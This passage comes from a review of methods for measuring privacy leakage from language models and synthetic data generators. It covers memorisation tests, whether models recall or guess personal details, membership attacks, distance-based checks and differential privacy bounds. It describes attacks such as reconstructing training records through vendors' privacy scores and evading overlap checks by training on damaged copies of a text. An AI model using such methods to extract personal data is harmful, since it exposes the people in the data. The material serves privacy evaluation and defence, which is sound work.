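In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues got models to reproduce a text without ever training them on an intact copy. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones, and trained existing models on these copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to output the original. A developer could use this method to teach a model a text while passing a check that looks only for shared word sequences.

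#### Extraction rates that fall to the baseline

Morris and colleagues object to treating extraction as evidence of memorisation, because a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string. Even when the prompt is natural, the model may produce the text through skill rather than memory. For example, a model that can add will correctly answer a sum it has never trained on.

Morris and colleagues trained models on different amounts of web text with duplicates removed, then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 64-token sequences. With very little training data, the models completed every training sequence. As the training set grew, the share they completed fell until it nearly equalled the share for 10,000 sequences not in the training data. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for a large enough training set without duplicates, all successful extraction comes from *generalisation*,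 the ability to predict new text from general patterns.

One measure of memorisation uses a second model as a baseline. The more predictable a text is to a model, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store it with that model's help. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits with the help of a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language, but only 60 bits when the tested model is available as well. The tested model then holds 40 bits of information about the passage that general patterns do not explain. The measure can detect memorisation even if the tested model would never output the passage, but the result depends on the choice of reference model, because a reference model that predicts poorly will make some general knowledge look like memorisation.

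#### The reply

Cooper and colleagues answer that neither study removed near-copies of training text from the sequences it treated as non-members. If a model completes a deleted passage from the US Constitution because a slightly different copy is still in the training data, it has memorised the passage. In their view, such passages were wrongly labelled as non-members and are not evidence against extraction. They add that a claim of memorisation always concerns a specific procedure and baseline. If one kind of prompt fails to separate members from non-members, another may still succeed.

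The first point is right about most of the text in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but they make it themselves. They attribute the completions to near-copies and simple patterns, and report that the models mostly complete text that was in the training data in some form. They mainly criticise the common practice of calling a text a non-member because it shares no long word sequence with the training data, and the two groups largely agree on this.

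The reply is weaker against Morris and colleagues, who used an already deduplicated dataset and removed the remaining exact duplicates themselves. Some near-copies may have survived, in which case the rate on their test sequences includes some memorisation, and equal rates on training and test sequences would not prove that there was none. But their experiment is a matched comparison, and when the rates are equal, Cooper and colleagues' test would not support a claim of memorisation either.

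How far that result extends is still disputed. OLMo 2 32B is far larger than the models that Morris and colleagues trained, and it reproduced 50-token endings for members at 18 times the false-positive floor. Repetition may partly explain this, because Wikipedia text appears on many other websites, whereas Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates. Their result is good evidence that a model may reproduce little of the text that appears only once in a very large training set, but it does not extend to famous books or widely copied pages.

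Near-copies raise a further problem for privacy, because a model can memorise a text without depending on any one document. Suppose a person's biography appears in slightly different versions on ten websites, and a model reproduces one of them exactly. A calibrated test can show that the model has memorised the wording, but not that it would have failed to produce it without that one page. The EDPB's comparison with and without John Smith's data would measure that dependence. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, which comes closer to that comparison, up to 40% of the completed sequences did not depend on any exact copy. If a developer deletes one of the ten pages and retrains, the model may therefore still reproduce the biography.

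## Do language models recall personal details or guess them from the prompt?

An e-mail address is much easier to guess than a 50-token passage. Suppose a tester prompts a language model with "Marta Lindqvist works at Halvorsen Tools. Her email address is", and the model outputs marta.lindqvist@halvorsentools.com. Neither the person nor the company exists, so the model can't have memorised the address. It can guess it from the prompt because many companies build addresses from the employee's name and the company's name.

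If a real Marta Lindqvist worked at a real company of that name, the same guess could be right. A tester who found her address in the training data might count it as leaked, even though the model would have given the same answer without training on it.

### Measuring the overlap with the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of the correct answer already appears in the prompt. They convert both to lower case, remove spaces and punctuation, and find the longest run of characters that occurs in both:

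overlap = length of the longest common run / length of the correct answer.

For e-mail addresses, they calculate this separately for the part before the @ and for the domain without its ending (such as ".com"), then average the two, weighted by length. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. The table shows the formula's results for four addresses that Marta might have, using the prompt above.

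| Correct address | Match before the @ | Match in the domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| marta.lindqvist@halvorsentools.com | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 1.00 |
| mlindqvist@halvorsentools.com | 9 of 10 | 14 of 14 | 0.96 |
| fox88@halvorsentools.com | 1 of 5 | 14 of 14 | 0.79 |
| fox88@gmail.com | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |

The tester then sets an overlap limit and computes the success rate only for answers below it. A model that merely completes naming patterns should do badly on these answers.

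### Results in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could take about 49,000 records from the training data. The records covered 32 languages, and each contained a name, an e-mail address and a phone number. The researchers prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an address or number and checked whether its most likely continuation contained the correct one. The table shows the results for the largest model.

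| | E-mail addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap, recovered | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap, not recovered | 0.50 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only answers with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero. The few exceptions include a Belarusian e-mail address with no overlap and two phone numbers, one English and one Swedish, with overlaps of 0.20 and 0.33.

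Half of the recovered phone numbers were French, and many French numbers in the data were nearly identical. In many of the hits that Luo and colleagues inspected, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that gave only a person's name, or the name and one other detail. With six such templates, translated into each language, the largest model gave 172 correct e-mail addresses, or 0.06% of all attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. When they used the English templates for every language, the model gave 307 correct addresses, and 130 of the 135 additional addresses were Gmail. They suggest that the word "email" in the English prompt makes the model more likely to produce "gmail".

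Finally, Luo and colleagues asked the models to list e-mail addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of the largest model's answers were real, including 2,074 phone numbers. They consider this negligible, partly because many of the outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". But the result for phone numbers needs a random-guess baseline. If one in every 1,000 possible numbers appears in the training data, random digits will be right 0.1% of the time. We can't tell whether 0.28% reflects luck or memorisation without knowing the actual share.

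### The baselines in earlier studies

Luo and colleagues say earlier work commonly treated the recovery of personal details as evidence of memorisation. Three of the studies they cite used baselines, but none of the baselines ruled out every other explanation.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo models, whose training data include e-mails from the energy company Enron. They excluded addresses ending in "@enron.com" because nearly all follow the pattern first name, dot, last name. This left 3,238 addresses at other organisations.

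When the prompt included five other people's email addresses at the same domain, the largest model got 37.06% right. A no-model baseline, a simple program that applied the most common naming pattern in those five examples, got 46.85% right, so the model's score is not evidence of a leak.

Other prompts gave the person's name but neither the domain nor the text that came before the address in the training data. The best of these recovered 1.24% of the addresses, or 40. Huang and colleagues then tried the same prompt on an equal number of addresses not in the training data and recovered 0.19%, or about 6. The difference is too large to be luck and is good evidence that the model had memorised some addresses. However, the two groups may not have been equally easy to guess, because they required each training address to have a domain that occurred at least three times in the e-mails but mention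 no such rule for the control addresses.

Their highest rate without a known domain, 8.80%, came from prompts containing the 200 tokens before each address, and they report no control for it. Of the 285 addresses recovered this way, 243 followed a standard naming pattern. But the recovered addresses appeared a median of 30 times in the data, compared with 6 for all addresses. Repetition makes memorisation more likely but should not make a naming pattern easier to guess.

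Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*) fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, company e-mails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They excluded every personal detail that the original GPT-2 could produce or predict. This removed famous names and details that could be guessed from the prompt, such as a name missing after "Hello" in a message that later mentions the homepage johndoe.com. After these exclusions, one of the larger models still generated about 23% of the personal details in the court cases.

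But the additional training also teaches a model general patterns in the new documents, such as a company's address format or the names common in a court's cases. The model can then guess details that the original GPT-2 could not, and using the original as the baseline means counting those guesses as leaks. A fairer comparison would use a GPT-2 trained on similar documents about other people.

The same problem affects one of their tests of differential privacy. The attacker had to pick the name or other detail missing from a court case out of 100 candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the ordinary model and 8% against the private one. Lukas and colleagues conclude that differential privacy does not fully prevent leakage. Some of the 8% may come from details that appear in many records, which differential privacy protects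 less well, but some may come from context, since a case about events in Poland makes a Polish name more likely.

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues) tested the OPT-1.3B model on people whose details were in its training data. Given the same prompt, the model on average assigned a higher probability to a person's own phone number or address than to another person's. This comparison does not control for naming patterns. A model that has learned only how companies form email addresses will assign a higher probability to marta.lindqvist@halvorsentools.com than to a stranger's address after a prompt about Marta.

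Another result from Kim and colleagues is harder to explain as guessing. They used the model's parameters to optimise an artificial prompt on 128 people, then tried it on 10,000 others. The share of phone numbers recovered exactly rose from 0.0047% to 1.3%. The rest of the prompt contained each person's name, e-mail address and postal address. A postal address may suggest the area code, but not the remaining digits. Apart from memorisation, one possible explanation is that the optimised prompt favoured an office number shared by several people in the data. Trying the same prompt on people outside the training data would help to test this.

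Researchers still measure memorisation by exact recovery. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found that even a Pythia model with 160 million parameters exactly reproduced 2.7% of the personal details they tested, and that larger models reproduced more. As with longer passages, some of that increase may come from better guessing.

### What an overlap limit misses

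Limiting overlap removes easy guesses, but it also removes some of the best evidence of memorisation. Nobody could guess fox88@halvorsentools.com from Marta's name and employer, so a model that produced it would almost certainly have memorised it. But a limit of 0.5 would exclude this address, because its overlap is 0.79 when the prompt contains the company's name. The limit would exclude even fox88@gmail.com, which has an overlap of exactly 0.50.

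A name in the prompt can help the model guess, and it may also trigger a memorised address that appeared next to that name in training. Removing the name to reduce overlap removes both kinds of help. Luo and colleagues call recovery at low overlap a necessary condition for a valid test of memorisation, but a model can memorise an address and produce it only when prompted with the owner's name.

Low overlap does not rule out guessing either. A model could guess an address in Latin letters by transliterating a Cyrillic name in the prompt, even though the two have no characters in common. The Belarusian address with zero overlap might be such a case. Luo and colleagues found no sign of this with name-only prompts, which recovered addresses only when the name was in Latin letters.

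The overlap limit compares different kinds of prompts rather than people inside and outside the training data, so it is not a control set. Luo and colleagues report a control test in an appendix, where they gave the model the same kinds of prompts for 16,826 records whose e-mail addresses did not appear in the training data. At every overlap limit, the success rate was nearly the same as for the training records, which is stronger evidence for guessing than the overlap limit alone.

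The test could still have missed a small leak. If the model recovered 1.08% of the addresses in both groups, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.18 percentage points, so up to about 90 of the 527 recovered training addresses could be due to memorisation. Luo and colleagues checked only whether the control addresses were absent from the training data, not whether the people were.

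These results may not apply to other models or to other kinds of training. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Enron e-mails, it recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for recovered addresses and 0.55 for the rest, a much smaller gap than in the multilingual model, so the prompt may explain less of GPT-J's success. Current frontier models are far more capable and may be better at both memorising and guessing. Luo and colleagues also tested only what models learn in their original training, while the high rates in Lukas and colleagues' study came from models trained further on a small set of sensitive documents.

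### The same prompts about people outside the training data

An experimenter could separate recall from guessing by randomly choosing whose details go into the training data, then using the same prompts for everyone. Clues in the prompts would help the model equally with people who were included and people who were left out, so the experimenter would not need to discard high-overlap cases.

Suppose the experimenter tests 1,000 people in each group whose addresses follow a naming pattern, and 1,000 in each group whose addresses do not.

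| | Correct, in training | Correct, not in training | Excess | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address follows a pattern | 420 | 400 | 2 points | ± 4.3 points |
| Address does not | 20 | 0 | 2 points | ± 0.9 points |

The excess is the same in both rows, but chance could explain it in the first. Detecting a 2-point leak among the guessable addresses would take nearly 5,000 people in each group. It is therefore most efficient to look for memorisation in unguessable details, though the control group lets the experimenter measure the leak among guessable details too.

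In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters that allow this kind of experiment. They generated biographies with nine attributes, including a name, nationality, birthday and random identification code. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, and removed existing documents that matched the inserted texts. They also trained otherwise identical models without the insertions.

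A tester can compare biographies in the training data with biographies that were left out, or compare how two models respond to a prompt about the same person. Some attributes are also easier to guess than others. Wei and colleagues chose names to fit each person's nationality, so a model can often guess the nationality from the name, but it has almost no chance of guessing the random code.

Memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised inserted text less well when the rest of the training data was larger, and could forget text that appeared only early in training. Their largest training set had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, so the rates measured in these models would not apply directly to commercial ones.

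For a model that is already trained, the closest substitute is to compare colleagues at the same employer, some with email addresses in the training data and some without. Their addresses would share a domain and usually a naming pattern. The tester would still have to match the two groups on seniority and how often their names appear online, because people whose addresses are published tend to be more prominent, and other training documents may contain more information about them.

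## When can an attack that only matches its baseline still leave a privacy risk?

An attack that does no better on members than on a control set may have missed a leak that another attack would find, so measured excess risk is only a lower bound on leakage. Giomi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool's results are only as representative as the attacks it runs.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, show how much the result can depend on the choice of attack. They picked one unusual person from a reduced version of the Adult census data and ran three published membership attacks against five generators, all trained without differential privacy. One attack describes each synthetic table by summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of each column, and another by the answers to many random queries. The third, DOMIAS, checks whether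 synthetic rows are more crowded around the target than real rows are. The table gives the AUCs.

| Generator | Summary statistics | Random queries | DOMIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| MST | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DPGAN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CTGAN | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

On CTGAN, DOMIAS scored an AUC of 0.56, which could be due to chance because the margin of error with the 200 test models used here is about 0.08. The query attack scored 0.80 on the same person, so a tester who tried only DOMIAS would have missed the privacy risk.

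Weak attacks can also succeed in combination. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, used an attack that combines distances between records, densities, and likelihood ratios. Each achieved little alone, but together they identified members well above chance. In language models, attacks with reference models found traces of training data that attacks using less compute had missed. For some generators, nobody has built a strong attack yet. Zamanlooy and colleagues left out diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the table for this reason, and a low measured risk for such a model would be weak evidence that it is private.

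### How averages hide victims

Even a strong attack can appear to match its baseline if the data leak affects only a few people. Suppose a synthetic table fully exposes 10 people out of 2,000 and reveals nothing specific about the rest. The leak can add at most 10 correct guesses, which would raise the attack's success rate by half a percentage point. If population patterns already let the attacker guess 30% of the secrets, about 3 of those 10 guesses would have been right anyway, so the leak would raise the success rate by only about 0.35 points.

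With 2,000 guesses about members and 2,000 about a control set, the margin of error at that success rate is 2.8 points, eight times the 0.35-point effect. To shrink the margin to the size of the effect, the tester would need about 130,000 guesses about each group, far more than the number of people in the table.

Ranking the guesses by confidence works better, as it did in Francis's method. In membership inference, a leak that exposes 10 of 2,000 members raises the AUC from 0.5 to only 0.5025. But in a test with 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, the ten highest scores would all belong to members by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

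A tester can also test only the people most likely to be exposed. If the attack is right about all ten such people in the training data, but only three of ten equally unusual people in the control set, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 650 tests. The tester has to choose the targets by a rule fixed in advance, such as their distance from their nearest neighbours, because anyone who attacks 2,000 people and then picks the ten best results will always find apparent victims.

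Giomi and colleagues suggest that attacking high-risk records would bring Anonymeter's result closer to the worst case.

### Training with and without one person's record

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, test one person at a time. They set up a game between a tester and an attacker:

1. The tester draws a dataset from the population and tosses a coin to decide whether to put the target's record in it.
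2. The tester trains a generator on the dataset and gives the attacker a synthetic table from that generator.
3. The attacker guesses whether the target's record was in the dataset.

Guépin and colleagues' coin-toss experiment is a version of this game. As before, the attacker trains practice generators with and without the target's record, but now has similar real data to train them on.

The attacker's *advantage* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An attacker who guesses right in 75% of the runs with the record and 75% of the runs without it has an advantage of 0.5. The runs without the record show how the attacker would guess if the target had stayed out of the data, so the game needs no control group of other people. The game repeats the EDPB's comparison for John Smith enough times to average out luck.

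Stadler and colleagues reported results separately for five random people and five outliers. They found that protection varied widely between records and generators, and that nobody could reliably predict who would be protected. An average over thousands of targets doesn't show this variation.

#### Cost and coverage

Testing thousands of people with a control split requires one trained generator and one synthetic table. Ganev and De Cristofaro trained between 500 and 2,000 generators to run Stadler and colleagues' attack on a single target, which took 2 to 121 hours. Even at two hours per person, one machine would need almost nine years to test all 39,074 people in the training part of Giomi and colleagues' Adult data.

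Giomi and colleagues used their fake generators to compare Anonymeter with Stadler and colleagues' software. For each generator, that software created 2,550 synthetic datasets to test attribute inference and 1,250 to test linkability, while Anonymeter needed only one. Anonymeter was ten times as fast, and the difference would have been larger with a real generator, which needs training.

Giomi and colleagues also object that results for a handful of targets, often hand-picked outliers, are weak evidence about a whole dataset. In their experiment, the linkability score for random targets barely changed as the leak grew. For outliers, the score jumped from indicating almost complete protection to almost none once about half of the training records had leaked. Their third criticism is that the method does not separate privacy violations from the data's usefulness.

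The criticism about coverage is fair if the test aims to estimate average risk. But the people most at risk may be few and unusual, and a random sample of targets can miss them. The third criticism does not apply to the membership game, because population patterns help the attacker equally in the runs with and without the target's record. It does apply to attribute inference if the tester counts correct guesses without subtracting those the attacker would have made anyway.

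A tester can combine the two methods by first using one control split to look for widespread leakage. They can then run with-and-without tests on only a few people with unusual records, since those tests take more computing time.

#### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair,

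Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The *privacy budget* ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, and δ is a very small allowance for this limit to fail.

Now let S contain every output that would lead the attacker to guess "included". If D contains the target's record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, this gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, so the attacker's advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105. The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and using both versions gives tighter limits:

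| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 11 | 99.998% | 99.998% |

An attack gives a lower bound on leakage, whereas differential privacy gives an upper bound that holds for every person, including outliers, and for every attack, including those not yet invented.

The upper bound can be too high to be useful. The DPCTGAN generators that Giomi and colleagues tested had an ε of 11 for the Texas data, 28 for the US Census data and 32 for Adults. As the table shows, even an ε of 11 permits an almost perfect attack. Giomi and colleagues acknowledge that such values may give no meaningful guarantee, but cite evidence that training with this much noise still reduces leakage in practice. When the bound is this high, the tester has to rely on attacks again.

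The guarantee also depends on correct software. Stadler and colleagues found that attacks on some published implementations exceeded the theoretical limit, so those implementations did not provide the promised protection. One easy mistake is to add noise during training but take other information directly from the real table. DPCTGAN, for example, takes the list of categories for its synthetic data from the original data. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis code, its appearance in the output can reveal that someone in the data had it. A with-and-without test can expose such errors but cannot prove there are none.

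### One released table or the whole model

A single synthetic table is only one sample of what a model can produce. Suppose a model has memorised a patient's record and reproduces it in 1% of the tables it generates. A test of one table will miss the leak 99% of the time, but a customer who requests 100 tables has a 63% chance of receiving the record at least once.

In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that claims of anonymity should cover the model and everything its users can do with it. Many vendors let customers generate unlimited data or request more rows of a particular kind, for instance to enlarge a rare group. A customer could use this feature to sample heavily from the part of the data where an unusual person stands out.

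Zamanlooy and colleagues attacked two diffusion models that generate tables, and in every setting their attack became more successful as the attacker received more synthetic rows. For one model trained on a small dataset, leakage rose drastically when the synthetic data grew to ten times the size of the training data. Annamalai and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with their reconstruction attack.

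If the owner publishes one table and deletes the model, outsiders can attack only that table, so the more relevant test is one run on the table. The result applies only to that table. If the owner later replaces it with a new one generated from a saved copy of the model, someone with both tables has more information than the attacker in the test had. If the training method is differentially private, its guarantee covers any number of tables from the same model, although retraining on the real data uses more of the privacy budget.

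### Comparing distances to training and held-out records

Many vendors and researchers check whether the synthetic records are suspiciously close to the training records instead of running an attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro examined 12 vendors in their 2023 paper and found that six relied on such checks and offered no differential privacy. They reported in 2026 that the European Commission had also used these checks to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

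Before training, the tester sets aside held-out records, usually as many as there are training records. The tester then finds the *distance to the closest record* (DCR) in the training data for each synthetic record and each held-out record. Held-out records come from the same population as the training records, so some will resemble training records by chance. The generator passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-out records are.

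The comparison usually uses the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of records fall. Often, a second check compares the number of exact copies, and a third divides the distance to the closest training record by the distance to the second closest. The third check helps detect synthetic records that are close to an isolated person's record.

The held-out records are a sensible baseline for resemblance, but a table that passes this test is not necessarily safe. Suppose 2,000 of 50,000 synthetic records are training records with one value changed. They make up only 4% of the table, so the 5th percentile of distance to the training data falls among the other records. If those other records are slightly further from the training data than the held-out records are, the table passes even though it contains 2,000 near-copies.

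Ganev and De Cristofaro give more extreme examples. A synthetic table that copies the entire held-out set passes every check because its distances are identical to the baseline, yet it reveals half of the sensitive records. In another example, they built a table from slightly altered copies of every outlier in the training data and a huge number of identical, harmless points. It passed every check but exposed every outlier.

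Deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones can increase the privacy risk. When Ganev and De Cristofaro filtered simulated data this way, the deletions left holes in the plotted data, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese". The holes in sparse regions showed where the outliers were.

#### When the scores themselves leak

Some vendors show customers the scores for each table and let them edit a table and have it scored again. An attacker can submit a table twice, once with the target's record added. If the number of exact matches increases, the target was in the training data. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's tests, this took two queries and less than a second, and it never failed. They also reconstructed whole records by changing one value at a time and using the scores to see whether they were getting closer. This attack recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data.

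Differential privacy in the generator does not stop this attack, because the scores are computed directly from the real records without any noise. A data owner can prevent the attack by keeping the scores secret, but this does not help the distance test detect leaks in the table itself. Ganev and De Cristofaro built the tables whose leaks the test missed by hand, so they do not show how often a real generator passes the test while leaking.

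#### Diffusion models that pass while leaking

Zamanlooy and colleagues compared a distance measure with strong membership attacks on two diffusion models, ClavaDDPM and TabDiff. They used a table of more than a million bank transactions and one of about 100,000 hospital records of patients with diabetes. The distance measure is the share of synthetic records that lie closer to a training record than to any held-out record. If the two sets are equally large and nothing has leaked, this share should be about 50%. For the membership attacks, they recorded the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate.

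Training ClavaDDPM for longer or on fewer records generally raised the distance measure along with attack success. But the measure did not reflect how much the white-box attack improved with longer training or, on the bank data, the effect of changes to the model's design. With TabDiff, the measure stayed close to its ideal value in nearly every experiment, even though the attacks succeeded and their success rates changed greatly.

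The main attack uses a different signal, the model's prediction error. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from records, so the attacker adds noise to the target's record and measures how well the model predicts that noise. A lower error suggests that the record was in the training data. An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute on the synthetic table and measure the substitute's errors instead. The model's error can therefore be lower on members even if no synthetic row is unusually close to one of them.

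The distance measure also did not change when the attacker received more synthetic rows. Each new row comes from the same learned distribution, so the share of close rows stays the same even though the attacker has more information.

These attacks did not need ideal conditions. Training only one practice model instead of many lowered the success of the main white-box attack by less than 3 percentage points. This suggests that a realistic attacker could exploit some of the leaks that the distance test misses.

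#### Two tests for synthetic images

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) combines a distance comparison and a with-and-without test to study three kinds of image generator, trained on handwritten digits and two sets of medical scans.

For the with-and-without test, they choose an image x from a rare class and train one model with it and one without it. They then generate many images from each model, estimate how likely each model is to produce something like x, and calculate

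ε ≈ ln( p(x | model trained with x) / p(x | model trained without x) ).

If the first model is twice as likely to produce such an image, the result is 0.69. This is an estimate for one image, whereas the ε of differential privacy is a limit for all of them, so a low value doesn't establish that the model is private. The estimate can also be wrong, because probabilities are hard to measure for data with as many dimensions as an image. Arroyo Galende and colleagues had to compress the images to a few dimensions first, and even then only one of the estimators they tried gave consistent results.

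They also describe the second model as having no access to the image's *class*. If they removed the whole class, the ratio would measure what the model learned from all the images in it, and could greatly exaggerate the effect of one image.

The distance comparison measures the gap between two curves, which show how quickly distances to the training images accumulate for synthetic and for held-out images. It uses only the size of the gap, not its sign, so that the result reflects both privacy and quality. A large gap can therefore mean that the synthetic images are either suspiciously close to the training images or too poor to resemble them. To use the result as evidence about privacy, a reader also needs to know which curve rises first.

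### Checking privacy measures by inserting known risks

Since passing a privacy test proves little on its own, a tester needs to know which leaks the test can detect. Giomi and colleagues checked Anonymeter by planting real training records in its input. In December 2025, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, proposed a broader version that inserts risk in three ways:

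- *Direct leaks.* They add between 0 and 100% of the training records to a set of unrelated real records.
- *Overfitting.* They let a generator overfit until its error on held-out data is up to twice the minimum.
- *Privacy budget.* They train differentially private generators with ε between 1 and 100.

They then check whether each measure rises with the inserted risk. With direct leaks, most measures rose in proportion and came close to 1 when every training record had leaked. But DOMIAS reached only 0.54 on Adult, 0.32 on the 1940 US Census and 0.03 on the Texas hospital data, where a tester who relied on it would have missed the release of the entire training set of 20,000 records.

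Overfitting is a more realistic source of leaks. The table shows the scores for RealTabFormer, a generator based on the language model GPT-2, at the highest level of overfitting.

| Measure | Adult | Texas | US Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Distance to closest record | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Singling out (Anonymeter) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Linkability (Anonymeter) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
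| Attribute inference (Anonymeter) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| DOMIAS | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

On the Texas data, counting exact copies missed almost all of the privacy risk, while scores from the distance measure and Anonymeter's attacks all rose sharply. The generator had probably produced many rows that differed from a real record in only one or two values.

Some measures also gave false alarms. Anonymeter's attribute inference should have scored about zero on direct-leak tables that contained no training records, but it scored between 0.08 and 0.22. In a separate check, Plasencia Palacios and colleagues randomised the secrets of 100 people, as Annamalai and colleagues had done. This removed nearly all the apparent success of GTCAP, an attribute-inference measure.

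The third method was uninformative. The measures barely changed as ε increased, but both differentially private generators had failed to reproduce the patterns in the real data, so their low scores are not evidence of protection.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that the distance measures agree closely with the attacks. They suggest the measures could be the better choice because they are more stable and much faster. The distance measure took 7 to 135 seconds per dataset, while Anonymeter's attribute inference took up to 27 minutes. Five of the nine authors work at Aindo, a vendor that Ganev and De Cristofaro list as relying on a distance test.

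That conclusion conflicts with the TabDiff results, probably because the studies used different attacks. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested only attacks that need no access to the generator, and most of these look for synthetic rows that are close to a real record or unusual in the same way. Both these attacks and the distance measure respond to heavy copying. Zamanlooy and colleagues' main attack can also detect changes in the model that produce no close rows. Agreement between the distance measure and the attacks that Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested is therefore weak evidence if both would miss the same leak.

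The inserted leaks were also large. The smallest direct leak involved 20% of the training records, which is 4,000 people in the Texas data. An experiment on that scale cannot show whether a measure would detect 10 exposed people among 2,000. To find out, a tester could copy the records of ten outliers into an otherwise harmless table of 2,000 rows and run every measure on it. The result of a test based on the 5th percentile would hardly change, because the ten copies make up only 0.5% of the table.
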